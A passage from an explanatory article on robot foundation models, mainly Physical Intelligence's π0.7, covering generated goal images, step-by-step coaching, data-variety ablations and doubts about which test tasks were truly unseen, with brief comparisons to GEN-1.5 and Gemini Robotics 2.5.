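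The scoring of the fridge task makes the size of that effect harder to interpret. Four of the task's six points are for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot that did this but never moved the plate would still score four. Only the other two points depend on reversing the direction.

The paper reports that, with goal images, the robot succeeded at folding shirts 80% of the time and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten expert human operators, controlling the same robot through the task for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9%. The model had trained on folding with smaller arms and on other tasks with the larger ones, so it had to combine a task and a robot it had only seen separately.

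The generated goal images seem to have helped when the instruction was hard to interpret, when the right action went against the training data, or when the movement had to change. They made little difference when a short, plain instruction was enough.

### What the pictures can and can't prove

π0.7 translates the goal from language into images, much as the DescribeWorld agents translate demonstrations into language. The user supplies no extra information, so the benefit must come from what the image generator has already learned.

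Part of that benefit is spatial detail, such as where the gripper should be, and part is probably a better understanding of the sentence. If a user asks for "the object I would use to eat soup", the generator can draw the gripper holding the spoon, and the policy only has to make the scene match. ReGuide splits the work in a similar way. In π0.7, the language specifies the new combination, and the picture shows a specific arrangement of it for the policy to aim for.

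The comparison changes more than the form of the goal, because the robot given pictures also gets help from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on web images. A language model of the same size that rewrote each instruction in more detail might have helped just as much.

Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, describes an early air-fryer experiment in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The robot succeeded 5% of the time at first, and 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. This anecdote is not a controlled comparison, but it means that a robot's low score on tasks given in sentences may partly reflect poor wording.

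Comparing language goals with image goals directly would require giving the robot goal images without the subtask sentence. This is possible because some training examples omit that sentence, but Ai and colleagues report no such test. They also didn't test goal images supplied by a person.

### Talking a robot through a new task

Coaching is another way to use language with π0.7. In a video in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, the robot hears only "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". After a few false starts it does part of the task, but it doesn't finish. It does much better when a person gives it one step at a time:

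1. The person says "open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato" and so on, waiting for the robot to do each step.
2. The system records these sentences along with what the robot's cameras showed.
3. After several sessions, the researchers train the high-level policy to produce the next sentence from the camera images, the task and the earlier steps.
4. The robot can then do the task without the person.

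After this training, the robot did about as well alone on five unseen tasks as it had with a coach. Nobody had to steer the arm through the new tasks, and steering is what makes ordinary demonstrations expensive to collect. Coaching also worked much better with π0.7 than with the company's earlier models, which generally couldn't follow the individual instructions.

Success with coaching is weaker evidence of recombination than success without it, because the person works out the sequence. The robot still has the hard task of carrying out "open the air fryer" on an unfamiliar appliance, but it doesn't have to work out that opening comes before loading. Least-to-most prompting also helped with SCAN's long commands by breaking them into steps, though there the model broke them down itself. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, said in an interview published in BusinessGhana that the robot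 can't yet make toast from a single request but usually can if someone talks it through the steps.

### The effect of varied training data

Ai and colleagues also tested whether varied data helps with new tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. On the short unseen tasks, the version that lacked the varied data did much worse than both the other version and the full model.

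Variety also helped, without more data, in the SCAN experiments with invented verbs and in Wang and colleagues' work with the index-code robot.

The π0.7 experiment is less precise, however. The most varied recordings are also the most likely to include something similar to the test tasks, such as wiping an object that resembles headphones. Removing these recordings may have reduced the variety, removed the nearest examples, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing only the recordings most similar to each test task, but they would first have to find them in a very large dataset.

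### Which tasks were really new?

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on unseen tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks were unseen. They know which tasks they set out to record, but a relevant movement may appear under another label or as an incidental part of some other task. They did exclude from training the recordings that robots had produced during tests of generalization.

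The air fryer shows how hard this is to check. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, the open dataset that ICRT also used. The company calls them quite different from the test. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato.

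Even with the clip, the result could still show compositional generalization. If the robot had handled similar food elsewhere and had seen a bottle go into an air fryer, putting a sweet potato in one combines familiar parts in a new way. But the clip makes the new step much smaller than it first appeared. The image generator may well have learned from pictures of food in air fryers during pretraining, which adds to the uncertainty.

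Ai and colleagues argue that compositional generalization is essentially remixing skills from other situations, and that users benefit either way if they no longer need to record every task. That is reasonable for someone who wants a useful robot, but researchers who want to find out which form of goal helps a robot recombine what it knows need to know which combinations were in training. Otherwise, they can't rule out that a picture or a sentence only helps the policy recall a task it has already learned.

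The shirt-folding result is more secure, because checking which robot made a recording is much easier than searching for every similar movement. LIBERO's tests of new pairings of object and destination are also clearer, since the robot training covers a short list of known tasks. But these tests are much simpler than kitchen work, and the models' pretraining is still hard to search.

### Newer systems, and the lack of outside tests

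No outside group appears to have published a test of π0.7 with and without generated pictures. Ai and colleagues compare it only with versions of their own models and with human operators. Physical Intelligence says robotics lacks standard benchmarks, which makes outside checks difficult. Independent tests may become easier, since the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that developers could join a waiting list to train and run its latest models. At that time, the company listed no named model newer than π0.7 among its research.

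GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, uses demonstrations instead of π0.7's goal images. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026) reports that a person does a task once with a pair of simple grippers, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions, without further training. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do. If that is right, the demonstration mainly selects a skill, as a language instruction does.

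In another test, the researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either object for this task, but its training data, which includes a very large number of recordings of people handling objects, may contain similar movements.

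Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the company tested it on more than 200 tasks, and the model's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the type of task. In Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoid robots using the system took loose parts from containers and arranged them in trays in the order each car required, with 96% success.

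None of these figures compares sentences with goal images or separates new combinations from familiar ones. The factory result came after several weeks of additional training, so it isn't comparable with π0.7's 60% to 80% on unseen tasks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that, according to Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks.
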